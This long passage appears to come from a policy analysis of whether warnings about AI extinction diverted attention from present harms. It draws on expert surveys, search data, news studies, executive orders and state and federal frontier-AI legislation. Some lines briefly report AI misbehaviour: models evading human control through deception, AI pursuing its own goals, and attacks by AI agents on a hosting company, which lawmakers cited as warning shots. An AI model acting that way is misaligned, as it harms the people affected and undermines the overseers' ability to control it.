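For each risk, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. Catastrophic meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy or privacy. Experts did this twice, once assuming that nobody takes new measures against AI risks and once assuming that governments and organizations take "pragmatic and cost-effective" ones. The table gives the average chance of catastrophe for five risks.

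| Risk | Without new measures | With new measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentrated power | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | about 17% | 9% |
| Companies or states racing to build AI | 16.6% | 7% |

The experts also took present harms seriously. They estimated that false information had a 12.8% chance of causing a catastrophe without new measures, and that inequality and unemployment had an 11% chance even with them. They gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance without new measures, and every risk, including discrimination and fraud, at least a 5% chance with them.

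"Catastrophic" covers very different amounts of harm, so these numbers don't mean that unemployment is almost as dangerous as AI-designed weapons. The financial threshold is a loss of $100 billion, which is equivalent to about 7,000 deaths at the US Department of Transportation's value of $14.2 million per life. That is about 140 times lower than the threshold of a million deaths. MIT FutureTech, the research group that ran the study with the University of Queensland, told experts to use the highest level that any type of harm reached. A crime wave that caused $100 billion in losses could therefore count as a catastrophe, and so could human extinction, which has no level of its own.

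The probabilities also can't be combined into an overall forecast as if the risks were independent, because they are not, as MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) points out. With 18 independent risks that each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 85%. The categories also overlap, since an AI that helps someone make a bioweapon could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities.

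The estimates may well be too high, since people who worry about AI are more likely to volunteer for such a study. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% for an AI catastrophe by 2030, although one tournament set the threshold at about 800 million deaths instead of a million. Saeri and colleagues say their results are within a factor of ten of those on forecasting platforms, but that is a wide margin for an estimate of 20%, because the platform's figure could be as low as 2%.

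All the experts in the study also saw the full list of 24 risks and picked up to three that most concerned them for the next five years. If they had spread their choices evenly, each risk would have been picked by at most 12.5% of them. Weapons and cyberattacks came first at 26.8%, followed by concentrated power (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%). Dangerous capabilities and the loss of a shared sense of reality tied for fourth at 21.6%. The leading concerns thus include both present harms and catastrophic risks, but the totals don't show whether individual experts picked both kinds or separate groups each picked one kind. The choices also differed from the severity ratings. For example, overreliance on AI ranked eighth as a concern but only twentieth in severity.

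The comparison between the two scenarios is the most useful one for a funder, because comparing options by expected value requires estimates of how much new measures would reduce risk. Experts thought new measures would cut the chance of a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities by about 10 percentage points, and the chance of one from weapons and cyberattacks by 9. But Saeri and colleagues did not specify the measures, so each expert may have imagined different policies, and they did not ask what the measures would cost. The largest reductions were for risks that started high, which could mean either that those risks are easier to reduce or that a higher starting estimate left more room for a reduction.

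## Search, news and social media data

People who tell a survey that they worry about fraud may never read about it. Searches, news stories and follower counts better reflect what people pay attention to in ordinary life. But the extinction warnings of 2023 were not randomly assigned, as Hoes and Gilardi's headlines were, so other events in the same weeks could explain a change in these figures.

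### The first attempt to use data

Throughout 2023 critics claimed that talk of extinction distracted from present harms, and their opponents denied it, but neither side offered much evidence. Grunewald, who works in AI governance and leans toward the side that worries about existential risk, seems to have been the first to look for some. Late that year he examined policy, Google searches, Twitter followers, grants and the history of environmentalism to see whether present harms had lost attention or funding since the spring, when GPT-4, the pause letter and the extinction statement all came out within eleven weeks.

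Grunewald found little sign that existential risk was crowding out present harms in policy. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 addressed bias, fraud, privacy and job displacement, and members of Congress had introduced bills on deepfakes, workers' rights and election interference. The exception was the British government's AI Safety Summit that November, where three of the four roundtables on risks covered subjects related to existential risk. Grunewald counted this as weak evidence of crowding out, because the organizers said that other international and national bodies were better placed to handle present harms.

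On Twitter, people known for their work on present harms gained followers at least as fast during and after that spring as before it. Whittaker, Bender and Narayanan each saw a sudden jump. But some new followers may have followed them because of the dispute. Reporters quoted Bender's objections to the pause letter, which could have brought Bender followers without leading anyone to read more about biased software.

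Grunewald also listed grants from the Ford and MacArthur foundations to three groups that work on present harms: AI for the People, DAIR, and the Algorithmic Justice League, which Buolamwini founded.

| Recipient | Ford, 2019–2021 | Ford, August 2023 | MacArthur, 2021 | MacArthur, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic Justice League | $0.21M (2019), $0.20M (2020), $0.57M over 5 years (2021) | $1.33M over 3 years | none listed | $0.50M over 2 years |
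| AI for the People | $0.30M (2021) | none listed | $0.20M over 2 years | $0.35M over 2 years |
| DAIR | $1.00M over 3 years (2021) | $1.10M over 2 years | $1.00M over 2 years | none listed |

These grants add up to $3.07 million in 2021 and $3.28 million in 2023. That 7% rise is less than US inflation over the period, and DAIR's total fell from $2 million to $1.1 million. So the table rules out a collapse in funding but doesn't show much growth. The evidence is also early, because foundations take months to decide on grants, and Grunewald could not tell whether MacArthur made its 2023 grants before or after the spring. Both foundations had already backed most of these groups, so a funder still choosing between work on bias and work on loss of control would be a better test.

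The comparison with environmentalism was first made to rebut the claim that catastrophic AI risk distracts from present harms. People who warn of climate catastrophe rarely hear that they are distracting everyone from overfishing, and the argument was that AI should be no different. Grunewald was not convinced. He thinks environmentalists seldom complain of distraction because hardly any of them care about present damage while dismissing future damage, whereas many people take that view of AI. Perhaps environmentalists should complain more, since air pollution contributes to about 10% of deaths worldwide and gets less attention than climate change. Santosh Harish, an expert on air pollution, said in an interview that climate change had not been a distraction, because rich countries took it up after they had dealt with dirty air and poor countries never forgot about the problem. Deaths from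 air pollution have fallen as a share of all deaths, but Grunewald notes that this could have happened even if climate change had been a distraction.

### The search regression

Grunewald's most formal test used Google search data from January 2022 onward. He wanted to separate the effect of interest in existential risk from the effect of interest in AI generally, which ChatGPT had greatly increased. In simplified form, his model was:

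searches for a topic = *a* + *b* × searches for existential risk + *c* × searches for AI + everything else

The number of interest, *b*, can be read as a causal effect only if we assume that searches for existential risk influence searches for the topic and not the reverse, and that "everything else" is unrelated to what else makes people search for existential risk.

Grunewald measured everything in standard deviations, a unit based on how much each series usually fluctuates. A rise of 0.3 standard deviations would take a topic from an average week to about the 62nd percentile. The table shows seven of his 14 topics. Its last column compares the months after existential risk became prominent with the months between ChatGPT's launch and that point.

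| Search topic | Estimated effect (*b*) | 95% interval | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | −0.3 | −0.44 to −0.10 | +1.3 |
| AI ethics | −0.1 | −0.24 to −0.02 | +1.0 |
| AI Now Institute | 0.0 | −0.13 to 0.29 | +0.9 |
| Meredith Whittaker | +0.1 | −0.06 to 0.35 | +0.6 |
| Algorithmic bias | +0.2 | −0.03 to 0.39 | +0.5 |
| Algorithmic Justice League | +0.3 | 0.06 to 0.49 | +0.3 |
| Emily Bender | +0.4 | 0.20 to 0.59 | −0.1 |

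The interval includes zero for ten of the 14 topics. Of the other four, the two that went down are issues, and the two that went up are a critic and a campaign group. We would expect this if the warnings drew attention to the people arguing about AI and away from the issues they were arguing about, but four results are too few to establish that. Copyright is also a poor measure of concern about AI, because people search for it for unrelated reasons, such as wanting to use a song.

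The rise of 1.3 standard deviations in searches for copyright doesn't contradict the negative estimate, because searches might otherwise have risen even more.

Grunewald checked the model on people famous for warning about existential risk, for whom the effect should be clearly positive. The estimated effect was 0.3 for the computer scientist Stuart Russell but only 0.1 for Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had called in *Time* for a shutdown of AI development, and −0.1 for the researcher Paul Christiano. The estimated effect of extinction warnings on searches was four times as large for Bender as for Yudkowsky, so the estimates probably reflect something else as well.

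### How a product launch could produce these numbers

A hidden common cause may explain the association between the two kinds of searches. Suppose a company releases a startling new model. Some people read about it and search for extinction, while others search for the Algorithmic Justice League because a reporter quoted its founder. The regression controls for searches for "AI", which also rise, but these may not capture how alarming the launch was. If each launch adds one standard deviation to searches for existential risk and 0.3 to searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, beyond what searches for "AI" would predict, the regression will estimate an effect of 0.3 even though neither kind of search caused the other.

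A common cause can also produce a spurious negative effect. Students may search for copyright less when the school year ends, and the extinction statement came out on May 30. The regression could then attribute the seasonal drop in searches to the statement.

The estimates near zero also don't rule out an effect. If launches increase searches for a topic while talk of extinction reduces them by the same amount, *b* is zero even though crowding out is real.

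Grunewald admitted that the causal model was inaccurate and called each of his five kinds of evidence weak, but he found them compelling together. They would be more persuasive together if their weaknesses were different, but his figures on policy, searches, followers and grants all come from a period when ChatGPT was raising interest in almost everything to do with AI, which could have hidden crowding out in all four. He also concluded that the dispute about distraction mattered less than the one about how large the risks are, since people who agreed on the risks would have little left to argue about.

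### What newspapers printed

Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024), in *Setting the AI Agenda*, looked at opinion articles in Swedish newspapers from January 2000 to October 2023. A search found 318 that mentioned AI, of which 74 were really about it. Three academics divided these up and classed 31 as mainly about short-term risks, 11 as mainly about long-term or hypothetical ones, including extinction, and 32 as not mainly about risk. After ChatGPT's release, articles on short-term risks increased the most, while those on long-term risks rose more modestly.

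Extinction therefore did not dominate the Swedish debate, though the sample is only 74 articles and one mathematician contributed to four of the 11 on long-term risk. There is also slight evidence in the sample that attention to one concern can prompt attention to the other. On February 18, 2023, *Göteborgs-Posten* ran an article accusing AI companies of playing Russian roulette. Six days later it ran another, titled "Scaremongering about AI hides the real problems" in translation. One of the study's researchers co-wrote the second article, so a colleague classified it.

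Larger studies use language models to classify articles. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) analyzed 16,312 English-language articles from 27 countries that reported harms or risks from AI between January 2022 and October 2024. About 50.6% covered societal risks such as job loss and political deception, 32.9% covered legal and rights-related risks such as privacy and discrimination, and 7.2% covered existential risks. These figures are rough, because in a test the model put about 15% of harms in a plainly wrong category. It did so badly on concentrated power that the researchers left that category out. The totals also combine almost three years of articles, so they can't show whether coverage changed in spring 2023.

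The result depends on how researchers draw the categories. In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), the same three researchers sorted articles from six countries with a different scheme, and 20% of the American articles covered "AI system safety, failures and limitations". That is nearly three times the figure for existential risk, but the category includes both chatbots with weak safeguards and the end of humanity. Left-leaning outlets wrote more about weak safeguards, while right-leaning outlets wrote more about the end of humanity. Right-leaning outlets also covered discrimination the most, partly because they complained that AI systems were biased against conservatives.

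In *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, Shen (2026) found that articles about AI risk grew from 0.31% of the *Wall Street Journal*'s output in 2016 to 7.70% in 2025. Shen used software to find recurring topics in these articles and matched them to seven types of risk. Privacy, misinformation, misuse and socioeconomic harm each had enough matching coverage to track, but discrimination and system safety did not. Bias therefore got little sustained coverage in the newspaper, but extinction can't have displaced it, because system safety also got too little coverage to track. If the growth in AI risk coverage displaced anything, it was mostly news about other subjects.

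Elite American newspapers seem to have generally focused on present-day AI. *Disappointment or hype?* (2026), a content analysis of three US dailies, found that they emphasized everyday uses and current impacts over speculative futures.

Common causes also complicate comparisons between countries. Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, found that North American news stories about AI were 15.1 percentage points more likely to carry a cautionary lesson than those from China, India and the Middle East. The extinction warnings may not explain this gap, because North American newspapers are more negative in general, and their articles on AI were less negative than their other articles. When Piper and Pearman compared stories with a similar tone, the gap shrank to 5 points. This adjustment may go too far, because a story can be negative because its author worries about AI.

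### The surge of September 2026

All these studies of how the news covers AI risks stop before autumn 2026, and nobody appears to have published a count of stories from the weeks after Jacob Coxon's resignation on September 8. But extinction clearly became major news. AFP published an explainer, *Doomsday tech* (2026), on September 11. In *ABC, NBC Evening News Lead with AI Doomerism, CBS Brings Nuance*, Bonilla (2026) reported for the conservative media monitor NewsBusters that two of the three big American networks had opened their evening newscasts with the warnings. By September 24, the press critic Karl Bode was complaining about weeks of such coverage in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'* (2026).

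A newscast that leads with extinction must cut or shorten other stories, but these accounts don't identify which ones. The surge also prompted some coverage of present harms. On September 14 The Intercept published Lennard's *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (2026), which directs readers to data centers and military AI. The radio program *On the Media* called its September 18 episode *How Extinction Entered the AI Debate*, but spent only about 20 of its 50 minutes on that debate. Most of the rest covered companies that manipulate chatbots through Reddit and chatbots' power to persuade people. Lennard and the program's producers might have covered present harms that week anyway.

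The AI Now Institute, which works on present harms and corporate power, still received plenty of press coverage later in the autumn. Its own list includes six mentions between October 27 and November 10, including in *Wired* and on NPR. One concerns the extinction debate, and others concern the midterm elections, which would have brought reporters to the institute regardless of what Coxon did. Without a count from the same weeks of an earlier year, it is unclear whether coverage rose or fell.

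A better study would classify every story in the same outlets for several months on either side of September 8, including stories unrelated to AI. It could then report how many stories covered fraud or bias, what share of AI coverage they made up, and which subjects lost coverage. A comparison with outlets that gave the warnings little space would help estimate how coverage would have changed without the warnings.

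### From coverage to decisions

Article counts can show levels and shares if researchers repeat them over time. Shares need careful interpretation because one story can cover several risks. In the 27-country study, the percentages for six categories add up to 115%, so some stories on extinction may also have covered jobs. Grunewald put each search topic on its own scale, so his figures can't show shares or whether more people searched for extinction or for bias.

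Even a perfect count would measure only the attention of journalists and their readers, and lawmakers often act on something else. Swedish academics debated AI in newspapers while the Swedish parliament stayed relatively quiet about it and the European Union wrote the law. Politicians wrote none of the 11 Swedish articles on long-term risk, but they may have discussed it privately with colleagues. A foundation can also redirect millions of dollars after reading an internal memo that the press never sees.

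Politics also influences the news. Shen found that the peaks in the series labeled "misinformation" came mainly from news about the EU's AI Act, American executive orders and state laws, and companies' voluntary safety commitments. If coverage of a risk and official action on it rise together, the action may have come first. Researchers need a legislature's agendas, drafts and votes from before and after the warnings to find out whether it changed course.

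## What government documents, hearings and executive orders address

American officials write more about protecting AI systems from attackers than about biased software or AI that escapes human control. In *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) examined 684 federal documents from January 2020 to January 20, 2026, including executive orders, enacted laws and bills that never passed. The documents come from AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies started by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

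An AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored how fully each document covered each of 24 risks. Hung and colleagues used these scores to calculate each risk's breadth and depth. Breadth is the share of all 684 documents that mention the risk. Depth is the share of those mentions that come with detailed measures against the risk, usually a paragraph or more. A bill that mentions discrimination only in passing therefore raises the breadth for discrimination and lowers the depth.

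| Risk | Documents that mention it | Breadth | Documents with detailed measures | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security of AI systems | 332 | 49% | 73 | 22% |
| Unsafe racing between developers or states | 251 | 37% | 41 | 16% |
| Privacy | 184 | 27% | 48 | 26% |
| Fraud and targeted manipulation | 160 | 23% | 62 | 39% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 123 | 18% | 40 | 33% |
| Cyberattacks and weapons | 112 | 16% | 48 | 43% |
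| Discrimination | 87 | 13% | 37 | 43% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 6% | 10 | 26% |
| Inequality and job quality | 36 | 5% | 7 | 19% |
| Concentrated power | 21 | 3% | 1 | 5% |

Dangerous capabilities get more mentions than discrimination, but almost the same number of documents contain detailed measures against each (40 and 37). Loss of control and economic harm both rank near the bottom. Only ten documents in six years contain detailed measures against loss of control, fewer than we would expect if fear of it had pushed jobs off the federal agenda. However, the totals combine all six years, so they can't show whether coverage changed after the extinction warnings of 2023.

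The counts probably understate how much the law already does about present harms, because AGORA usually leaves out general laws that apply to AI without mentioning it. A scammer who clones someone's voice is still committing fraud, and an employer whose hiring software rejects Black applicants because of their race is still breaking civil rights law. Experts in the MIT Delphi study rated finance extremely vulnerable to fraud, and only 20% of the documents on fraud mention finance, but banks were heavily regulated long before AI. It is harder to think of an older law that would cover an AI pursuing its own goals.

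The data have other weaknesses. The researchers compared AI models with human reviewers on only six documents before choosing Claude. An appendix also swaps the definitions for two labels, fraud and cyberattacks and weapons, so those two rows may be switched. Every document counts equally, so an executive order like President Biden's from 2023 counts no more than a minor bill. AGORA's entry for that order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, tags it with nine risk factors and 22 governance strategies and marks it as defunct.

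### State committees left out loss of control

State officials were much more interested in bias and jobs. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) found that 31 states had set up committees to study AI and that 18 had published reports, most of them in 2023 or 2024. It compared the risks in these reports with those in 65 research documents, using the same 24 categories as Hung and colleagues.

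| Risk | State reports | Research documents |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 61% | 63% |
| Systems that work worse for some groups | 50% | 17% |
| Fraud and targeted manipulation | 44% | 40% |
| Inequality and job quality | 44% | 41% |
| Concentrated power | 16% | 41% |
| Cyberattacks and weapons | 16% | 57% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 11% | 25% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 0% | 48% |

None of the 18 reports discussed AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones, although most came out within about 18 months of the extinction statement. The committees mentioned discrimination, fraud and job quality about as often as the researchers did. These findings are good evidence that concern about extinction did not dominate the states' study of AI. They also give some support to the opposite complaint, that officials who focus on present harms can overlook catastrophic risk altogether.

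The comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap. The research documents are in the sample because they classify AI's risks, whereas many of the committees also had to advise on economic growth and government services. The 48% is therefore a share of risk catalogs, not of researchers who worry about loss of control. The 16% is only three of 18 reports, and the gap on concentrated power was not statistically significant.

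The committees were more interested in AI's benefits than in any of its dangers. Migineishvili and colleagues scored how thoroughly each report discussed benefits and risks in nine areas. For government services, benefits received 30 of 36 possible points and risks received 21. For agriculture, the reports described benefits but no risks.

The choice of advisers may have contributed to this. New Jersey's committee consulted 35 outside participants, 19 from industry and only three from civic groups. Companies are unlikely to volunteer that they have too much power, though the researchers did not test whether committees with fewer industry advisers wrote more about corporate power.

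### Congress from 2017 to 2026

Members of Congress were becoming more interested in AI's social effects well before ChatGPT. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, used keywords to sort 1,477 tweets about AI that members sent from 2017 through 2019. The shares about ethics, which included bias, inequality and safety, and about competition with other countries both grew from almost nothing, to about 50% and 25% respectively. A tweet could count under both headings, so one share could grow without reducing the other.

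Attention to ethics was already growing before 2023, so any later rise might have happened without the extinction warnings. Schiff's data can't show whether it would have, because the ethics category combines bias with safety and the tweets end in 2019.

Schiff also tested whether the public influenced Congress. In weeks when the public tweeted much more about AI than usual (by one standard deviation), members of Congress tweeted about it 22% more than their average. The increase was 20% for tweets about innovation, 13% for ethics (which could easily have been chance), and close to zero for competition. People who tweet with #AI are not typical voters, but the result is a reason to doubt that public worry about bias or extinction automatically reaches lawmakers.

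In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. One hearing was about journalism and another was about election deepfakes. Witnesses at the second of the six included the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, who had both signed the pause letter.

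Leach agrees with critics that the senators neglected present harms, but doesn't blame talk of extinction. Instead, Leach points to three beliefs that company witnesses expressed and senators adopted: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that American companies must lead it. Sam Altman told the first hearing that OpenAI hoped to build tools that would help cure cancer, but admitted that its current systems could not. At the second hearing, the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses".

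The belief that nobody can stop AI also weakened the case for preventing catastrophe. Blumenthal thought superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away, yet said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen." On Leach's account, the same optimism about AI was outweighing concern about both present harms and catastrophic risk. But Leach was looking for beliefs that served the industry and chose quotations to illustrate them. Without a count of how long the senators spent on each subject, we can't tell whether discussing extinction also left them less time to discuss bias.

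By 2025 the race with China had become more prominent. *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025), from the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors light regulation, compares two Senate hearings. At the first, in May 2023, senators and witnesses discussed licensing AI developers, and Altman asked for regulation. At the second, held in May 2025 and called "Winning the AI Race", he said that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous". R Street concluded that competition with China was now Congress's dominant concern about AI. Two hearings are weak evidence for that, especially since different committees held them and control of the Senate had changed in between.

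*Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026) describes a roundtable that a House Oversight subcommittee held on April 16, 2026. William Timmons, a Republican, asked whether the law should ban AI systems from using a person's likeness to make pornography. James Walkinshaw, a Democrat, worried that federal workers were giving sensitive data to chatbots. Eli Crane, also a Republican, asked whether the AI race might mean "engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, did not expect AI to kill everyone but wanted the government to fund safety research seriously.

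Raising a second concern at a roundtable takes only a few minutes. A better test of the distraction argument would be a committee that has time to advance only one bill and must choose between deepfakes and catastrophic risk.

### Executive orders under Biden and Trump

President Biden's order of October 30, 2023, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), covered both concerns. In it, Biden promised to enforce consumer protection laws against AI fraud and said the government would not tolerate AI that worsened discrimination in hiring, housing or health care. He called for workers to have a say through collective bargaining and opposed AI that subjected them to undue surveillance. He also promised to address dominant companies' use of chips, computing power and data against their competitors.

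The same order dealt with catastrophic risk partly by defining a "dual-use foundation model" as a large general-purpose model that could seriously threaten security or public health. Its three examples of such threats were helping people without expertise make biological or other weapons, carrying out powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. Biden signed the order five months after the extinction statement, and Grunewald was right to count it as evidence against crowding out. However, the order's list of principles doesn't show how agencies divided their staff among them.

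President Trump revoked Biden's AI order on January 20, 2025, the day he returned to office. According to Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*, the revocation was one item in a longer order. Revoking Biden's order removed his commitments on civil rights and labor along with those on frontier models. In a later order, published in the Federal Register (2025) on January 31, Trump told officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to write a new plan for AI.

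The administration's website, *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, describes the goal as winning "a race to achieve global dominance". In July 2025 Trump signed one order to promote exports of American AI technology and another that barred the government from using AI models with what the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) calls "ideological biases or social agendas". The concern about bias thus shifted from AI that treats some groups of people worse than others, under Biden, to AI that promotes political views, under Trump.

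In December 2025 Trump signed an order against state AI laws. Earlier that year R Street had argued for a federal law that would preempt, or override, state ones. Its examples included a New York bill on frontier models and a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination. A broad preemption law could remove protections against both frontier-model risks and algorithmic discrimination.

Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, returned to frontier models. It still credited American success to light regulation but acknowledged that advanced AI creates new national security concerns. The order asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before releasing them. Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, treats this as a sharp change of policy.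 The change was less sharp in practice, since companies can decline the review and the government can't block a release (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026).

This time the executive order did not address the two concerns together. Greenberg Traurig's *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists three main elements: cybersecurity, the voluntary reviews and a higher priority for prosecuting cybercrime. Prosecuting cybercrime may help some fraud victims, but the list does not mention discrimination or labor.

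The order renewed attention to frontier models but not to civil rights, though the timing makes it unlikely that one crowded out the other. Trump had dropped Biden's civil rights commitments more than 16 months earlier, and there is no sign that he would have restored them if he had ignored frontier models. The order also came three months before the extinction warnings of September 2026, so concern about hacking is a more likely cause. At the April roundtable, many lawmakers had worried about Anthropic's Mythos model, which the company said could break into banks and government agencies.

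The September warnings also did not lead directly to binding federal rules. On September 29, Trump signed an order making "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). Technology executives signed their voluntary safety standards the same day. The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

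### Did competition with China displace both?

Present AI harms and catastrophic AI risk entered federal policy in the same executive order in 2023 and left it on the same day in early 2025. A change of president explains this better than the idea that attention to one concern reduces attention to the other. Competition with China seems to have replaced them as a priority, since it featured in the 2025 hearing and in the administration's stated goals.

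But competition was already a theme before 2025. Schiff found that attention to it grew in Congress from 2017, alongside interest in ethics, and Biden's order said the United States should lead in AI. National defense was also prominent. ETO's *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA* found that most of the AI provisions Congress enacted between 2020 and March 2025 came from annual defense bills.

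Competition can also be a reason to take risks seriously. At the April roundtable, Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, warned that the country could lose its competitive edge if Congress failed to act on national security concerns about AI. Under Trump, the administration began treating competition mainly as a reason to remove rules.

The Trump administration might have revoked Biden's order even if China had no AI industry, because a president who thinks regulation stifles business has a reason to do so. Some of the order's commitments would barely affect the race with China, such as its call for standards against unlawful discrimination when courts and federal agencies use AI. If fear of China were the whole explanation, Trump could have kept those and dropped only what slowed developers down. He revoked the entire order, which suggests that a broader opposition to Biden's policies,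 and to regulation, mattered at least as much as China.

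## Why deepfake and child-safety laws passed more easily than frontier-risk laws

While the Trump administration was dropping federal rules on AI, states kept writing their own. *How Deepfake Regulation Dominated State AI Policy in 2025*, a review by the tracking firm MultiState, counted 144 state AI laws in 2025, up from 99 in 2024. Sixty-seven of the 2025 laws dealt with deepfakes. Only three states have enacted frontier-risk laws, which place duties on the developers of the most capable models to prevent catastrophe.

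Frontier-risk laws are no longer stalled in the states, since California, New York and Illinois all have them. They remain stalled in Congress, which has also been slow to pass laws on present harms.

### Deepfakes and chatbots

In *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025), MultiState concluded that 110 of the 136 AI laws it had found by November placed no mandate on private companies that build AI systems or use them in their business. Most of the 110 forbid particular uses of AI or let victims sue over them. A few of the deepfake laws go further. Texas, for instance, requires apps and websites that host sexual deepfakes to remove them within 72 hours of a reasonable request.

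Congress set a similar national rule with the TAKE IT DOWN Act. The Senate passed it by unanimous consent and the House by 409 votes to 2, and President Trump signed it in May 2025. The act makes it a crime to knowingly publish sexual images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires online platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a victim's report.

In 2026 the states turned to companion chatbots, which people use as friends or romantic partners. Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, gives a count from New York University's Center on Technology Policy, which found 109 new state AI laws by July 1. That was slightly fewer than the 121 it had found by the same date in 2025. (The center counted 159 laws for the whole of 2025 against MultiState's 144, so its figures for 2026 shouldn't be set beside MultiState's for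 2025.)

Fourteen of the new laws cover companion chatbots or similar products. Eight came from states where Republicans control the governorship and both legislative chambers, and six from states where Democrats do. Most build on laws that California and New York passed in 2025. California's SB 243 requires companies to tell users that a companion chatbot is not human if users might think otherwise, and to have a procedure for dealing with talk of suicide. For minors, the chatbot must also suggest a break every three hours. The parties still disagree about how strictly companies should check users' ages and how much control parents should have.

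### Frontier-risk laws after the 2024 veto

California's legislature passed the first major frontier-risk bill, SB 1047, in August 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, include a way to shut a model down, and hire an outside auditor every year. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. He objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost and didn't consider whether people used them for anything dangerous.

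Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, a lighter bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. It requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, report serious safety incidents, and send the state's emergency office a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. SB 53 dropped the earlier bill's requirements for a shutdown mechanism and yearly audits, as well as its general duty to take reasonable care.

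New York followed in December 2025, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act after lawmakers agreed to bring it closer to California's law. Illinois lawmakers passed SB 315 in spring 2026. It resembles the other two but restores one SB 1047 requirement, a yearly audit by an outside firm. By October, the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) listed all three states as having enacted frontier-risk laws. The institute, a generally pro-market think tank, called mandatory transparency "the right starting point" for such a fast-changing technology.

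Connecticut adopted only one piece of this model, protection for whistleblowers at frontier developers.

### Three proposals in Congress

Congress considered several frontier-risk proposals in 2026 and had enacted none by early December. Three of them received particular attention.

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). It also covered job training, AI literacy, cybersecurity and international standards (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, 2026). Obernolte and Trahan spent seven weeks gathering comments, then turned part of the draft into a separate bill with narrower preemption of state laws, according to a press release on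 Capitol Releases.

That bill is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Obernolte introduced in July. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the bill had five original cosponsors and would require risk-management plans, independent audits and incident reports, with heavier duties for larger developers. Under the bill, the secretary of commerce could also issue emergency orders against a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to a summary from the Office of Representative Lori Trahan (2026). Each violation of that section would cost a company up to $10 million per day.

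Republican Senators Ted Cruz and John Thune and Democratic Senator Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a third proposal. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarizes a Reuters report on its terms. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care, which would require them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in court. The negotiators had not published any text by mid-September.

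On September 16, ten House members from both parties, including Trahan and Obernolte, wrote to their leaders (Office of Representative Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026). They cited recent incidents as "warning shots", including attacks by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This looked like the kind of policy window that Kingdon described, with an alarmed public and a finished bill. But the House was about to leave for a recess until early November, as CBS News reported in *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026). By September 29 the Senate talks had also stalled. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) quotes Cruz as saying that a committee could take up the bill only in the weeks between the election and the new Congress.

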